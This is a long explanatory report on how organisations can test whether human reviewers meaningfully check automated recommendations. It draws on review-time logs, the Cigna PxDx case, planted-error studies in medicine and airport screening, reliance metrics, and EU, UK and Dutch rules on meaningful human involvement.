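The comparison tested whether the log had the right times for events such as arriving, logging in and leaving. Even perfect agreement would not show what the physician read while logged in. An observer in the room could also see that the physician was on the phone or talking to the patient, but couldn't tell whether the physician had taken in a result on the screen.

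### How long alerts stay on screen

Alert dwell time is how long a warning stays on screen before the user deals with it. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites figures from the wards of a large academic health system. Alerts that users had to act on or acknowledge appeared there 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours of staff time. That works out at an average of 4.8 seconds per alert. The paper also cites research in which clinicians ignored as many as 96% of alerts.

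Clinicians could be reading some alerts carefully, even though the two figures together suggest that 4.8 seconds is too short to read one. They would average 4.8 seconds if they dismissed 90% of alerts in two seconds and studied the other 10% for 30 seconds. They might be picking out the alerts that matter, which is what a hospital would want.

Repeated alerts can also make response times misleading. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that postponing an alert about a patient's smoking saved clinicians no time compared with completing it, partly because postponed alerts came back. A clinician who has already read an alert can dismiss it in a second when it reappears, so an analyst who counts each appearance separately will find many one-second reviews. It would be fairer to add up the time each clinician spends on the same alert for the same patient.

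*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, a study of a hospital emergency department in Korea, recorded overrides but could not determine how much alert fatigue contributed to them. The researchers suggest further studies with devices such as eye trackers, which can measure whether a physician paid attention to an alert.

### What eye tracking adds

An eye tracker can show that an operator did not look at an open panel, or that an operator was reading during a minute without mouse activity. Glasses with a built-in tracker can also detect when the operator looks at a sheet of paper or a second screen, which solves two of the problems in the table.

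Eye tracking gives stronger evidence that a caseworker didn't read something than that they did. If a caseworker's eyes never landed on the payslip, the caseworker almost certainly didn't read it during that review. But a fixation, a moment when the eyes rest on one spot, usually for a fraction of a second, shows only that the text was in view. The caseworker may have read the figure or may have been thinking about something else. In the spacecraft experiments, some people opened the right readings but could not report them correctly, and an eye tracker might well have recorded a fixation on every reading.

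To find out whether someone understood what they saw, a researcher has to ask them or give them a task that depends on understanding it. An office could occasionally hide a claim straight after the decision and ask the caseworker what income the payslip showed. A caseworker may have used the figure properly and forgotten it a moment later, so repeated wrong answers would be stronger evidence than a single one.

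### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per case

The best-known accusation based on review times concerns Cigna, a large American health insurer. In March 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that Cigna's doctors had refused over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022. According to internal documents, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

The refusals came through a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks whether the diagnosis on a bill is one for which Cigna considers the treatment necessary. If it is, Cigna pays automatically; otherwise, the claim goes to a company doctor. Former employees told ProPublica that doctors signed the refusals in batches without seeing patients' records. A former Cigna doctor said a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

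If the average of 1.2 seconds is right, the doctors can't have opened and read patients' files in the time recorded. The report also cites a company spreadsheet that credited one doctor with 121,000 refusals in two months. Someone who did nothing else for eight hours a day, over 40 working days, would have had less than ten seconds for each. This argument is in some ways better than the one based on the average, because it doesn't depend on how the software timed a batch. It still requires the spreadsheet to be accurate, and Cigna didn't respond to ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

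Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, and argues that the figure wouldn't support the case against the company anyway. Cigna says the doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. That is much less to read than a patient's file. Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* reports Cigna's statement that a physician reviews each unmatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time. At 1.2 seconds each, 50 claims would take a minute. A doctor could skim 50 pairs of codes in that time and might spot an odd one, but could hardly give each claim separate thought.

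The two sides therefore disagree about both what the doctors were supposed to review and how long they took. Cigna also says in its public defence that it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that it automatically pays 94% of the claims it processes this way. No doctor is involved in those payments, so they don't show how carefully doctors considered the remaining claims.

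Review times can't show whether the refusals were wrong. If a policy doesn't cover a test for a given diagnosis, refusing to pay is correct under that policy, even if the decision takes a fifth of a second. ProPublica describes one patient whose vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover, and refused again on appeal, before an outside reviewer judged the test necessary. An error rate can't be calculated from one case, or from successful appeals, since Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. According to the former doctors, the spreadsheet counts only refusals, so it doesn't show how often a doctor overrode the software and approved payment.

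The figures also do not show that the doctors had automation bias. They may have had little faith in the software and followed the procedure their employer designed. If so, training them to be more sceptical would achieve little unless they also had more time and access to the records.

Cigna's customers sued in July 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits but let some of the customers continue with two others, under federal employee benefits law and California unfair competition law. The judge used the 1.2-second figure in his reasoning and accepted that doctors who spend so little time on a request could not oversee the algorithm. But a court must treat the plaintiffs' allegations as true at that stage, so he did not find that the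 figure was accurate. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied the allegation and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", though it admitted using the process to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

The case was still at the evidence-gathering stage in August 2026, when the two sides filed the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The filing proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to ask to proceed as a class action, and Cigna until 11 January 2027 to respond. The court had already set the trial for 30 November 2027. The evidence may show how Cigna measured the time and when the clock started on each batch, which ProPublica's report doesn't explain.

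### Minimum times

An office can apply the reading-time argument by flagging every review shorter than a set minimum. The safest minimum is the time needed for the essential check. If a decision depends on a 300-word letter from the landlord, and people read about four words a second, a review of under 75 seconds is too short for reading the whole letter. Experienced caseworkers may know which paragraph to look for, so timing several of them would be better than relying on this calculation.

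If a review is shorter than the minimum reading time, the caseworker didn't read the letter in full during the logged time, though they may have read it the day before. A longer review shows only that they had enough time to read it. If the software blocks decisions until the minimum has passed, some people will simply wait, and their logged times will reach the minimum whether or not they read the letter.

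A lower threshold gives firmer evidence about fewer reviews. In the example at the start of this section, the five-second threshold flagged 48% of all reviews, and 56% of those were inattentive. Suppose half of the inattentive reviews but only 2% of the attentive ones take under two seconds. A two-second threshold would then flag about 16% of reviews, and 91% of those would be inattentive. It would miss the other half of the inattentive reviews, so the office couldn't treat the unflagged ones as sound.

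### Mixture models

A fixed threshold treats a review of 4.9 seconds as suspicious and one of 5.1 seconds as fine. A mixture model avoids the sudden jump by assuming that the times come from two overlapping groups, one fast and one slow. It estimates the size of each group and the spread of its times, and then gives each review a probability of belonging to the fast group:

P(fast group if time is t) = π × f₁(t)/(π × f₁(t) + (1 − π) × f₂(t))

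Here π is the fast group's share of all reviews, and f₁(t) and f₂(t) describe how common a time of t is within the fast and slow groups.

Suppose the model estimates that 30% of reviews belong to a fast group with a median of three seconds and 70% to a slow group with a median of 40 seconds. If the logarithms of the times follow normal curves with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.8, a five-second review has a 92% chance of belonging to the fast group. The chance falls to 49% at seven seconds and 4% at ten seconds.

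These are probabilities of belonging to the fast group, and the model cannot show whether that group is inattentive. The fast group might be simple renewals and the slow group new claims. The model can also find two groups when the times follow a single lopsided curve, because two normal curves may fit it better than one. A caseworker who is looking at their phone with a claim open will end up in the slow group.

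The office can first fit the model separately for each type of claim and each caseworker. If the fast group disappears, it probably reflected the mix of work. If it remains, the office can observe a sample of reviews from both groups, or ask caseworkers right after a review what the documents contained. It should choose any threshold using one set of reviews and test it on another, because a threshold chosen to fit past data usually performs worse on new data.

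The most useful check is whether fast reviews let more errors through than slow ones. The office can compare how well caseworkers tell the system's errors from its correct outputs in fast and slow reviews, using claims of similar difficulty whose right answers it knows. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, quick decisions were no less accurate, though they may have been on easier cases. If caseworkers catch errors as well in fast reviews as in slow ones on comparable claims, the office has no reason to treat speed as a warning sign.

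## How do planted errors and unaided judgments test the indicators?

To compare how often operators catch errors in fast and slow reviews, the office needs claims whose right answers it already knows. It can create them with planted errors, which are deliberately wrong recommendations that it puts in the queue to see whether the operator catches them. It can also record the operator's own answer without the recommendation. Either test can confirm or refute a suspicion raised by the logs, but both can also change how the operator works.

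### Planting errors in the queue

Planted errors must be ones that a competent caseworker could detect. Closed claims are a good source, because an audit or appeal may have shown what the system got wrong and which document revealed it. To check that an error is detectable, the office can give the file to several experienced colleagues without the system's recommendation. If only half of them reach the right answer, a caseworker's failure to catch the error is weak evidence of carelessness. The group who worked without the aid in the first spacecraft experiment provided a similar check.

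The evidence against a planted error also has to be strong enough to outweigh the displayed score. Carla, who uses both the file and the score correctly, overrides only 11% of wrong recommendations at 95% confidence, because the evidence against the rest is too weak. If the office planted typical errors at that score, she would look negligent. A payslip showing twice the income that the system recorded would be a fairer test.

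Planted errors should cover every confidence band, because a caseworker may check uncertain recommendations but accept confident ones without checking. But too many planted errors make the confidence score less accurate. Suppose 200 recommendations scored at 95% include ten real errors. If the office adds ten planted errors, 20 of 210 recommendations are wrong, and only about 90% are correct. A caseworker who noticed this would have good reason to trust the score less. The office should also exclude planted cases from its ordinary override rates and calibration checks.

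No applicant should lose support because a caseworker missed a planted error. The safest method is to copy a closed claim and change the names and dates, so that no payment depends on the decision. If the office instead alters the recommendation on a live claim, it has to hold the decision until someone has checked it, and the delay could harm the applicant. But a caseworker who phones the landlord about a copied claim will discover that it is a test, so the most careful staff are the most likely to find out.

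### Scoring catches and false alarms

A caseworker who overrides everything catches every planted error, so the office also needs cases in which it knows the recommendation is right in order to count false alarms. Suppose Jonas and Katja each see 20 planted errors and 60 recommendations known to be right. Both catch 15 errors, but Jonas overrides three of the right recommendations and Katja overrides 30. His error discrimination is 75% minus 5%, or 70 points, while hers is 75% minus 50%, or 25 points. Asking for a reason with each override would help separate real catches from lucky ones.

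Even Jonas's result is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for 15 catches out of 20 runs from about 53% to 89%, so he might miss anywhere from one error in nine to nearly half of them. If the office spreads the 20 errors over four confidence bands, he sees only five in each. The interval for four catches out of five runs from 38% to 96%.

Planted errors give a useful figure for a team much sooner than for one person. If ten similar caseworkers together catch 150 of 200 planted errors, the interval narrows to 69–80%. That result could show that the team has a problem, but not which caseworkers need help.

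### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have long used a kind of planted error. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The security officer, or screener, then learns whether they caught it. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback.

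Airports also judge screeners by their hit rate, the share of these images they detect. At many airports, EU rules require a screener who falls below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before returning to work. The hit rate doesn't include false alarms, so a screener who flagged every bag would score 100%.

At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, the average hit rate was 88%. The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the projected images for realism. The screeners judged that 24% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, and that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found at least one of these problems in 34% of the images. The share was 65% when the software had projected the threat onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it had projected the threat onto a bag.

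Screeners who learn to spot flaws in the planted images could get a high hit rate without being good at finding real weapons. But the raters were looking for flaws and had no passengers waiting, so screeners at work may notice fewer. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the system still serves its purpose, because two-thirds of the images looked realistic.

Operators can also recognise a claim as planted, perhaps because its explanation mentions a child who appears nowhere in the file. The office could ask a few colleagues to separate planted claims from ordinary ones. If they do no better than chance, the planted claims are probably realistic enough.

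### The prevalence effect

A well-disguised planted error can still produce a misleading catch rate, because people miss rare targets more often than common ones (the prevalence effect). Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people searching for rare targets look at fewer objects in each image and decide faster that nothing is there. They also become less willing to report a target, so they raise fewer false alarms.

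Part of this change is sensible. If the office gives Carla a test and tells her that half the recommendations are wrong, she should override whenever the evidence points even slightly against a recommendation, and would catch 77% of the errors. In her ordinary work, she should catch 11% of the errors among recommendations with 95% confidence. She reads the files equally well in both situations, but a manager who took the test result as her usual catch rate would greatly overestimate it.

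Chen and Howe tested whether planted targets could improve breast screening. Volunteers searched for a faint letter T in the first experiment and a blurred disc resembling a tumour in the second. Targets appeared in 4% of the images. In one condition, two people searched each image. In the other, one person searched each image, and the researchers planted enough extra targets to raise that share to 44%. They told the volunteers about the planted targets and gave feedback on them.

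In the first experiment, volunteers took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image contained no target when there were planted targets, and 13.5 seconds when there were none. But in the second experiment, hits and false alarms both rose, and the volunteers' ability to distinguish targets from other images stayed about the same. Chen and Howe concluded they could not recommend a clinical trial. Because the number of people searching each image also differed, the experiments don't isolate the effect of planting targets.

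They also describe studies of baggage screeners and cervical-cancer specialists in which short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, did improve this ability. The effect wears off within a few dozen images. An office that planted all its errors in one week would therefore mostly measure how staff behaved that week.

Keeping planted errors rare makes the test more realistic but much slower. If the office plants an error in one of every 100 cases, a caseworker who decides 200 claims a month sees two a month and takes ten months to reach 20. Telling caseworkers about each error they miss may improve their work, but may also make their later results less typical of unmonitored colleagues. In the spacecraft experiments, people who had seen the aid fail checked more thoroughly afterwards.

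### Recording an initial judgment

Planted errors show whether a caseworker rejects bad advice, but not what the caseworker would have decided without it. In a two-step design, the caseworker records an initial judgment, sees the recommendation and then makes a final decision.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, explain why the first step matters. If someone accepts correct advice, they may have recognised that it was correct or may simply have had the same answer already. The researchers therefore exclude cases in which the initial judgment matches the advice, and measure two things in the rest:

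relative AI reliance = wrong initial judgments corrected after right advice/all wrong initial judgments followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right initial judgments kept after wrong advice/all right initial judgments followed by wrong advice

When there are only two possible answers, the rate of switching to wrong advice is one minus relative self-reliance, and the rate of rejecting right advice is one minus relative AI reliance. Suppose Jonas uses the two-step design on 200 claims:

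| Initial judgment | Recommendation | Claims | Final decision follows recommendation | Final decision overrides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 144 | 144 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 8 | 12 |

His relative AI reliance is 21/30, or 70%, and his relative self-reliance is 12/20, or 60%. He was right on 82% of claims before seeing the recommendations, and the system was right on 87%. His final decisions were right on 88.5%, slightly better than he or the system did alone.

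Jonas switched from a right answer to a wrong one eight times. That is 4% of all claims and 28% of his switches, but 40% of the cases where he could have made this mistake. Only the last figure measures how well he resists wrong advice. Neither reliance measure includes the six claims on which he and the system were both wrong, so the office also has to report his overall accuracy.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance have to be read together, because someone who becomes more willing to accept any advice will correct more of their mistakes but also abandon more of their right answers. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations based only on features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review,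 reports that explanations affected relative AI reliance in Schemmer and colleagues' study of 200 people but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance.

Someone who never considers the advice would have perfect relative self-reliance and zero relative AI reliance. Guo and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that people consult the recommendation before deciding, but an office can't assume this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, finds still limited research on whether these measures are valid across different kinds of work.

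### How asking first changes the result

Asking operators for an initial judgment makes them think about the case before they see the advice, and automation bias may consist of skipping that step. This order can reduce reliance on wrong recommendations, as can the designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that experts who decided first were less likely to use the AI's advice even when the AI was more accurate. A caseworker who normally agrees with the AI by reflex could therefore look independent during the test and go back to agreeing afterwards.

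The office can measure this effect by asking for initial judgments on a random sample of claims. If caseworkers override 12% of recommendations in the sample and 6% elsewhere, and the difference is too large to be due to chance, asking for their judgment first has changed their behaviour. Planted errors in both groups of claims would show whether the extra overrides corrected mistakes.

The two judgments can also be made at different times or by different people. If one group decides a set of claims with the system and a comparable group decides the same claims without it, nobody has to commit to an answer first. Comparing the groups shows how much the recommendations change decisions on average, but not which individuals switched.

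### Pathologists and tumour-cell estimates

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They counted an answer as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for a type of DNA test.

In the 560 assessments with AI, experts moved to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. In 29 of these cases they corrected a wrong judgment, and in the other 38 they gave up a correct one. Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 to get an automation bias rate of about 7%.

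That denominator includes every case in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate of switching from a right answer to wrong advice must be higher. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for five of the 20 images. Then at most 140 assessments could have involved a right first answer followed by wrong advice, and the experts would have switched in at least 27% of them.

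Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who estimates 24% one week could easily estimate 27% two weeks later, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often this happens. The AI did bring the experts' estimates closer to the true percentages on average.

Half the assessments had a ten-second countdown. Experts overturned correct judgments in 19 of the 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of the 280 without it. In those cases, their final estimates missed the true percentage by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 points without it. With so few cases, this is only weak evidence that time pressure makes the mistakes worse.

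For numerical judgments like these, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate)/(advice − initial estimate)

If a caseworker first sets a monthly award at £400, the system recommends £600 and the caseworker settles on £500, the weight is 0.5. If the caseworker instead moves away from the advice to £300, the weight is −0.5. Rosbach and colleagues mainly used a version that always lies between 0 and 1, and found an average of 0.51. That version ignores the direction of the change, so it would give the caseworker who moved to £300 a weight of 0.25, as if they had partly followed the advice.

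### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) planted errors at a much higher rate. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. For each mammogram they saw a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

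| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly after a right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists clearly responded to the suggestions, but the table doesn't show how much harm the wrong ones did. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers didn't compare these results with readings made without AI. If very experienced radiologists would have rated 65% of the mammograms correctly alone, right suggestions helped them by about 17 points and wrong ones hurt them by about 20. If they would have rated only 50% correctly alone, nearly all of the gap between their results with right and wrong suggestions came from the right ones helping.

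The size of the effect may also differ in clinical practice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, points out that 12 errors in 40 is far above the rate for systems in clinical use and that no patient's care depended on the readings. Radiologists who noticed the frequent errors could become more suspicious, while the ten correct suggestions at the start could make them more trusting.

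*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in seven of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. This supports the idea that experience protects against automation bias, but each group was very small.

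A planted error can also be a missing warning. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers assessed 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The benefits office could test for omission errors in the same way, by copying a claim that should trigger a warning and removing the warning.

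### Physicians and wrong advice from a language model

A randomised trial can measure the effect of planted errors by comparing people who receive them with people who don't. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of this kind that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

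Physicians who received only unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some with planted errors. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by an average of about 28 points.

According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger. But the control group had good advice, so the difference between the groups reflects both the loss of that help and any harm from the errors. Sánchez notes that the trial also can't show whether the training was useful, because every physician had received it.

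### Testing whether the signals predict catches

An office can use planted errors to test whether its two log signals work. Suppose an office with 60 caseworkers calculates each person's confidence-override slope and explanation engagement from several months of ordinary claims. Over the next ten months, it plants 20 errors for each caseworker, along with recommendations known to be right. If the signals work, the caseworkers whose logs looked better in the first period should show better error discrimination in the second.

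Using separate periods prevents feedback on planted errors from affecting the signals. But 20 planted errors per person give only a noisy estimate of each person's catch rate. Suppose caseworkers' true catch rates vary around 75% with a standard deviation of 10 points and have a correlation of 0.5 with the slope. The correlation between measured catch rates and the slope would then be only about 0.36, and the office would need nearly 60 caseworkers for an 80% chance of detecting it. Noise in the slopes would increase the number of caseworkers needed.

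A correlation also wouldn't show that reading explanations helps, because conscientious people may both open the panel more often and catch more errors. The correlation could even be negative. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI used its explanations slightly more often (correlation 0.26), while those who made more use of the underlying evidence said they relied on the AI less. Frequent use of the panel might therefore indicate trust rather than checking.

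To test whether the confidence score itself affects caseworkers' decisions, the office can vary the score at random. It could show the same planted error with a score of 60% to some caseworkers and 95% to others. Staff like Carla would catch 68% of such errors at the lower score and 11% at the higher one. Staff like Dan, who ignores the score, would catch 47% at both, so the 14-point gap in his ordinary override rates would disappear. Eva, who reads only the score, would show the largest response, so the office also has to vary the score on correct recommendations and count false alarms. It should use copied claims, since a false score on a live claim could lead to a wrong decision about a real person.

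The office can test the explanation's effect by making the panel available on a random half of the copied claims. Suppose caseworkers catch 66% of planted errors when it is available and 62% when it isn't, and open it in 40% of the cases where they can. If the panel affects only the decisions for which they open it, it raises the catch rate in those cases by 4/0.4, or 10 points. But detecting a difference between 62% and 66% takes about 2,250 planted errors in each half, by the formula used earlier to compare two override rates. With 60 caseworkers and 20 errors each, the office has 1,200 in total, so it could detect only a much larger effect, such as a rise from 50% to 70%, which needs about 90 in each half.

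### The closest published studies

No published study appears to have used this full design on people doing their ordinary work. The closest experiments randomise part of what people see, but they use written cases or online tasks.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and planted errors in three of them. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), but the trial can't show which piece of information helped. It tested whether the display improved reasoning,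 not whether a physician's logged behaviour predicts if they will catch errors.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, randomised whether 240 people had access to explanations while judging used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations improved accuracy by making people more willing to follow the advice in general, but didn't help them tell right advice from wrong. If the same happened in the benefits office, making the panel available could improve final decisions without making caseworkers better at catching the system's errors.

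Sánchez proposes monitoring override rates and testing clinicians' unaided skill as indicators of safety, but says this still needs prospective validation.

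## What do regulators ask for, and how does monitoring change behaviour?

European and British law requires some organisations to have a person who can question an automated decision, but it doesn't specify how they should prove that the person does so. Regulators' practical advice includes logging overrides and planting errors, but not comparing override rates by confidence or counting how often operators open explanations.

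### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets rules for high-risk systems, including those that public bodies use to decide who gets benefits. Article 14 requires the company that builds such a system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. The design must also enable them to stay aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

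These duties concern the conditions for a good review, and the Act sets no minimum override rate or share of errors that an overseer must catch. A company might try to meet the awareness requirement with a training video and an on-screen warning, but the evidence that warnings work is weak. In the recruitment experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, a warning made people check more without clearly improving their choices.

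Article 14 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Organisations can find the date for their systems in the current text of the Act.

### Meaningful and token involvement under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a social benefit. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

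Human review removes a decision from the scope of Article 22 only if the review is genuine. AP, the Dutch data protection authority, quotes EU guidelines that require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must also consider all the relevant data. AP adds that nobody has yet fully defined "meaningful", and the passages it quotes give no override rate or review time for judging whether a review qualifies.

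In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A log in which loan officers nearly always follow the score might be evidence of such reliance, although frequent agreement could also mean that the score is accurate.

A notice from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, describes a fine that the Dutch data protection authority (AP) imposed in 2026. Uber had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had not told drivers enough about how it made these decisions. Uber has appealed. Because the AP found that the decisions were fully automated, the case doesn't show how much human review would have been enough.

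The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, lists three concerns that the Dutch data protection authority (AP) raised about the tools the Belastingdienst uses to select people for checks. One was that human intervention after selection was not always meaningful, or that the Belastingdienst could not yet show that it was. An organisation can therefore face criticism even if its staff review cases carefully, because a log entry that records only "accepted" is no evidence of a careful review.

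### The UK's 2025 reform

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. They treat a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations can now make most such decisions, though stricter conditions apply to those that use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a person to intervene.

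A failed review therefore has different consequences in Britain and the EU. If a British employer discovers that its managers are rubber-stamping scores, it can improve the review or treat the decisions as automated and provide the safeguards. An EU employer that treats the decisions as automated must also fit one of the three exceptions.

The UK regulator, the ICO, had not finalised its guidance on the new articles by mid-November 2026. It published a draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March, and the consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026). On 13 November, its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

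Regulations dated 12 May 2026 also require the ICO to write a statutory code of practice on the subject (Burges Salmon, *Automated decision making*, 2026). In October the ICO was still collecting evidence for the code, with a deadline of 20 November (Rijo, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, 2026).

The ICO has already applied the new definition to recruitment. In its *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on automated hiring, most employers said their tools only supported decisions, because a manager looked at the scores and chose whom to take forward. The ICO often found evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' scores or answers. In its case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager studies the green candidates, reviews some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them.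 The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button to reject the candidates.

This approach assesses each decision separately, so an average can hide the problem. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the tool rates 100 green, 200 amber and 700 red. The manager reads the answers of every green candidate and half of the amber ones, which is 20% of all applicants. If the employer counts only the candidates invited to interview, the figure could be 100%. Neither figure reveals that the manager read none of the 700 red applications. The employer would have to report the reading rate for each colour, much as the benefits office would report override rates for each confidence band. (The colours describe how suitable a candidate is, not how likely the tool is to be right.)

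EPIC, an American privacy group, argues that the ICO's guidance has a "massive loophole" because it may not cover a person who acts solely on the system's conclusion. The case study partly answers this objection, since the ICO counts the rejections of red candidates as automated. But the ICO can apply that reasoning only if it can tell whether a person reviewed a case or just glanced at it, and an employer's log may not show the difference.

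Asking organisations whether they check the output doesn't solve this problem. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the new guidance's likely effects, cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% reported no oversight. The employers in the recruitment report also believed their managers were reviewing candidates properly.

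### What regulators suggest measuring

The ICO's *Human review*, part of a toolkit for auditing AI systems, lists steps that meet the regulator's expectations. These include logging when and why reviewers override the AI, and giving reviewers manageable caseloads, adequate training and enough independence to influence senior decisions.

Asking for reasons only for overrides would favour acceptance, as it did in Poland. The toolkit also recommends recording what reviewers considered in making their final decision, which would cover acceptances too. The benefits office could ask for a one-line reason on a random sample of acceptances. A reason such as "Payslip matches declared income" is more informative than a click, although a caseworker could type it without checking the payslip.

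Older ICO advice was for organisations to use logs to look for automation bias. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the regulator wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the system and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its output. Because both conditions must hold, a caseworker who accepts 98% of recommendations from an accurate system and can explain a sample of them would not be flagged.

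AP's consultation draft of March 2025 goes further. It describes counting how often reviewers reject the algorithm's outcome as a simple method that can be a starting point for further investigation. It also recommends giving reviewers feedback on their accuracy and tracking complaints and objections from the people affected. AP published the final guidance on 23 July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), lists override rates among the metrics for ongoing monitoring.

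The ICO and AP both suggest "mystery shopping", a form of planted error. In AP's draft, the organisation introduces misleading data or outputs and checks that the reviewer detects them. But the ICO, which lists the exercise as an option rather than an expectation, refers to giving misleading information "if the human disagrees with the AI". That seems to test whether reviewers stand by a justified disagreement under pressure. A caseworker could pass AP's test and fail the ICO's, like the Polish counsellors who knew a profile was wrong but left it unchanged.

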